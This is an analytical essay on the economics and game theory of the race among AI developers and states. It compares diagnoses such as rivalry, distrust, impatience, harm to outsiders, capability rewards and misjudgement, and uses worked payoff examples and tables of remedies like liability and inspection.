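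A reader of the essay objected that the benefit of winning might exceed the harm of disaster, because the winner could direct the use of vast resources. If the benefit were three times the harm, the threshold would rise to 75%. The reader added that individual leaders might race because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. The author doubted that government officials think this way but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

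Tan raises a stronger objection with a model of a race already under way. The model in effect sets p to zero in the trust formula, so no catastrophe, however large, makes restraint worthwhile. He concludes that even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not slow the race.

The probability p that a rival will hold back is rarely zero. Anthropic delayed a model in November, and rivals can respond to what they see. If c is 160 in the RAND example, a 10% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify holding back too. But a chance that low is enough only for players that believe the danger is very large.

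Conitzer suggests how habit could lead players to the worse outcome of a stag hunt. Two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable, and both are used to lighting small candles. Then the shops start selling only large ones. Each neighbour expects the other to keep lighting candles, and if the house is going to burn down anyway, each might as well enjoy the light. Developers may likewise expect one another to pursue self-improving AI because they pursued weaker systems.

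Some races are neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues sort races into four "worlds", which they call harmony, preemption, trust and subversion. In preemption both states race, which includes the prisoner's dilemma but is broader. Trust is the stag hunt. In subversion only the leader pauses, and reassuring either state would not change that, since the leader already pauses and the laggard already expects it to.

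### Impatience

Impatience explains less of the incentive problem than people often assume. Tan's result holds at any discount rate, and in the earlier examples of a distant prize and funding risk, patience itself can lead a developer to go fast.

A defender of this diagnosis could answer that danger makes people impatient. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), in which a higher risk of extinction leads people to discount the future more and invest less in reducing the risk. If that is right, impatience could grow as AI becomes more dangerous, but it would still be a response to danger and not the original cause of the race.

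### Harm to people outside the race

Catalini and colleagues locate the problem in the harm to outsiders when firms deploy AI agents whose work nobody has properly checked. *The Role of Cooperation* adds that some of this harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, is hard to trace to any company, and that future generations cannot penalise anyone for the harm they suffer.

Developers have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe because it would harm them too. But a developer that counts its own loss in full still counts only a fraction of the total. Even the two racers in Tan's model deploy too early, because each ignores the other's losses. A developer's share of the total loss is much smaller when the rest of humanity is at risk.

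Another objection is that companies consist of people, many of whom care about the effects of their work. *The Role of Cooperation* accepts this, but assumes that companies seek only profit in order to study a bad case, and warns that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. Concern for others reduces the problem, but a company whose staff gave strangers one tenth of the weight they gave themselves would still ignore most of the harm to strangers.

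### Rewards for capability

In the race game that people played for money, the faster option, Unsafe, earned a player more than Safe in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han call this structure a deadlock, because two players who both choose Unsafe also earn more in that round than two who both choose Safe. The game becomes a dilemma only over the whole race. Two players who always choose Safe then do better than two who always choose Unsafe, provided that always choosing Unsafe carries more than about a 13% risk of losing everything.

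A repeated version of the RAND model shows how such rewards undermine cooperation. Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, that both countries keep to the baseline, and that each would accelerate forever if the other accelerated. With the earlier numbers, a country that accelerates first gains 16 only if AGI arrives in that round, so its expected gain is 1.6. It also incurs the loss c, because a race will eventually produce AGI. The countries can therefore sustain the baseline whenever c is above 1.6, far below the 16 needed when they choose only once.

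Now suppose that, until AGI arrives, racing also brings each country 1 more per round than keeping to the baseline. On average, nine rounds pass without AGI, so a permanent race earns each country an extra 9. The cost must now be above 10.6. A small reward in every round can remove most of the help that repetition gives cooperation.

Other industries also reward speed, but the pressures that keep their products safe are weaker in AI. Drug companies hurry to market, yet they test their products. *The Role of Cooperation* attributes this mainly to regulation, liability and customers, which make safety failures expensive for the company that causes them. In AI, customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may be unable to predict how it will fail. Waiting to see which products cause harm is a poor method if a single failure could be irreversible. A sudden leap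 in progress might also give a developer a huge advantage before the market had time to react.

### Racing by mistake

The diagnoses so far assume that developers see their interests correctly. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race hard in a situation that does not reward speed, just as champions could play their best chess at an event where every prize was for checkers. Developers cite the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments depend on speed being in the developers' interests, which their hurrying does not establish.

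*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is against a state's own interests. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. It then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race raises the chance of several largely independent kinds of catastrophe, such as a preventive war by a state that fears losing or the misuse of a system that obeys its owner perfectly. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would not prevent either. A race also wastes safety research, since a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a country unwilling to stop.

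The paper lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because being first may not bring dominance. Rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and a small lead in AI may not give a country military superiority. A country that relied on very rapid AI self-improvement to extend its lead would also be more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no country would dominate.

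These changes weaken the case for racing but do not overturn it. With the final payoffs, a country gets 3 against a careful rival whether it races or not. Against a racing rival, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any doubt about the rival still favours racing. The paper uses these numbers only to rank outcomes, however, and sets aside the possibility that extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory. If accounting for this lowered the payoff for racing alone to 2, the game would match the earlier stag hunt, and holding back would require only 50% confidence that the rival would do the same.

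*Against racing to AGI* answers the objection that a rival may race anyway by arguing that no rival is certain to do so, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. It argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, citing low government investment in the most advanced systems and the free movement of researchers between laboratories. That judgement was about states, and it fits the leading companies of late 2026 much less well.

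Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that incentives explain most of what developers do. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that game theory explains some of it, since an engineer may reason that the danger will be the same whoever takes the job and that the pay is excellent. But Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on optimism, familiarity with extreme risk, and beliefs that people state without really feeling them. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, whereas Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25% and presented the remaining 75 to 90% as good news.

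Yudkowsky and Soares say that their account of other people's minds is largely guesswork. It also has to explain why leaders who state such high risks carry on. Rivalry explains this more directly, because a leader who thinks others will build AI anyway may continue at almost any level of risk. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people started citing Chinese competition later and did not give it as the reason when OpenAI began.

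Their selection argument is less speculative, because it doesn't require anyone to be unusually biased. Those who took the danger most seriously did not found AI companies, so the founders are mostly people who had convinced themselves it was manageable. Suppose ten people could each start a company, and each independently has a 10% chance of underestimating the risk enough to start one. The chance that at least one does is about 65%, even though the typical member would refuse.

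Anthropic's recent conduct is consistent with both explanations, misjudgement of the danger and rivalry. The company delayed a model after Amodei revised his view of the danger, but he still ties any slowdown to the American lead over China.

### Removing one cause at a time

An example can separate the causes. Suppose a developer can delay a launch to run safety tests that cut the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points. A disaster would cost the developer 40 and other people 400, so the tests are worth 0.05 × 440 = 22 to everyone combined. The delay costs 4 in sales. If there is a rival, the delay also costs the developer 20 in business that goes to the rival instead, which is not a loss to society because the rival gains it.

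Suppose also that the developer pays nothing for harm to outsiders and wrongly believes that the tests would cut the risk by only half a percentage point. The table shows the results of removing these causes in every combination.

| Cause removed | Value of the tests to the developer | Cost of the delay | Does it run the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 24 | No |
| Rival | 0.2 | 4 | No |
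| Harm to outsiders (full liability) | 2.2 | 24 | No |
| Misjudgement | 2 | 24 | No |
| Rival and harm to outsiders | 2.2 | 4 | No |
| Rival and misjudgement | 2 | 4 | No |
| Harm to outsiders and misjudgement | 22 | 24 | No |
| All three | 22 | 4 | Yes |

Any one of the three causes is enough to make the developer skip the tests. A monopolist that judges the risk correctly still skips them because it counts only its own loss. A fully liable monopolist skips them if it misjudges the risk, and a fully liable, well-informed developer skips them if it has a rival. With other numbers, one remedy could be enough. If the rivals could take only 10 from each other, full liability and accurate beliefs would lead both to run the tests.

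*The Role of Cooperation* notes that a company able to keep competitors out would have less commercial incentive to develop AI responsibly, since dissatisfied customers could not go elsewhere. In the earlier example where each step raised income by half, a company kept taking 5% risks even with no rivals.

Greater patience would not change the results in the table, because the calculations already give future losses full weight. Impatience alone would have to be severe to make a developer skip the tests. For example, if the disaster came five years after the launch, a fully liable and well-informed monopolist would skip them only if it valued a dollar next year at less than about 71 cents today.

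Full knowledge of rivals also makes no difference here, since a developer that tests gives up 20 whether its rival tests or not. It would help if the gain from overtaking a careful rival were smaller than the loss from being overtaken, say 15 against 20. A liable, well-informed developer would then test if it knew that its rival was testing, because 22 is more than 19, and skip the tests if it knew that its rival was not, because 22 is less than 24. Knowledge would therefore help if the developer wrongly suspected its rival of skipping tests, but if the suspicion was right, knowledge would only confirm it.

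Agreement about the risk keeps the most optimistic developer from setting the pace for the others, but the developers may still all be wrong. Two developers that both think the tests cut the risk by half a percentage point will both skip them, even if that estimate is too low.

Rewards for visible progress can cause the same failure on their own. If investors added 20 to the value of a company that launched on time, a delay would cost even a monopolist 24. The monopolist would then skip the tests even if it were patient, well informed and fully liable.

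### Which diagnoses can hold together

Harm to outsiders is compatible with all the other diagnoses, because it concerns people who are not players in the game. Rivalry and distrust cannot both apply to the same player making the same choice, because rivalry means speed is best whatever the rival does, while distrust means speed is worse when the rival is careful. They can still apply to different players, as when a leader wants to pause and a laggard does not.

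Both can also be true of a repeated race. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that each developer chooses between grim trigger and always going fast. At a discount factor of 0.9, two developers that use grim trigger get 30 each, and two that always go fast get 10 each. If one uses grim trigger and the other always goes fast, they get 9 and 14 respectively. The choice between these strategies is a stag hunt, although every round is a prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger is the better choice for a developer that is more than about 6% confident its rival will also use it. At a discount factor of 0.6, that threshold rises to 50%. Impatience therefore makes distrust more damaging, even when impatience alone would not cause a race.

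The claim that racing is in nobody's interest and the rivalry diagnosis cannot both describe the true payoffs, but they are compatible if players mistakenly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND example, two countries that think the cost c is 10 when it is really 30 will both accelerate, expecting 50 each. They get 30 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 60. If they knew the true cost, they would be in a stag hunt and could agree to hold back.

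### What each remedy would leave unsolved

| Diagnosis | Remedy it implies | What the remedy would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | A rule that binds every developer, with penalties for breaking it | Limits that are too loose because everyone underestimates the danger or ignores outsiders |
| Distrust | Inspection and other ways to verify that rivals are careful | The temptation to break away when speed pays even against careful rivals |
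| Impatience | Long-term funding, and owners who cannot force a quick return | The pull of a large future prize, and harm to outsiders |
| Harm to outsiders | Liability, compulsory insurance or a tax on dangerous development | Misjudged risks, and damage too great for anyone to pay for |
| Rewards for capability | Audits and safety ratings that customers and investors can use | Harm to people who are neither customers nor investors |
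| Misjudgement | Independent research on the risks and on what winning would bring | Competition between developers that understand the danger |

Liability is the hardest of these to apply to a catastrophe. If the developer in the testing example could pay outsiders at most 30 in damages, it would value the tests at only 3.5, and even a well-informed monopolist would skip them. Tan argues that liability would still help, because the faults that could cause a catastrophe could also cause smaller disasters that a company would survive and have to pay for. This works only if developers expect small disasters to be reasonably likely. Catalini and colleagues also propose that governments pay for the tools and data needed to check AI systems, because a court can't assign blame for a failure that nobody can trace.

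Agreements among companies also need someone to enforce them. *The Role of Cooperation* compares self-regulation in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. Observers generally regard the nuclear scheme as more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. States have no such regulator. They could threaten to sabotage one another's projects, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that this would probably only buy time, because better algorithms would eventually let developers make progress without large data centres that rivals could attack.

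The order of the remedies can also matter. In a single round of the RAND example, two countries that put c at 10 would gain nothing from inspecting each other, because each would accelerate even if it knew the other was being careful. If new evidence persuaded both that c was 30, each would hold back once inspection made it at least 53% confident that the other was being careful. Research on the danger could therefore make verification useful where it would have failed before, provided both countries believed the results.
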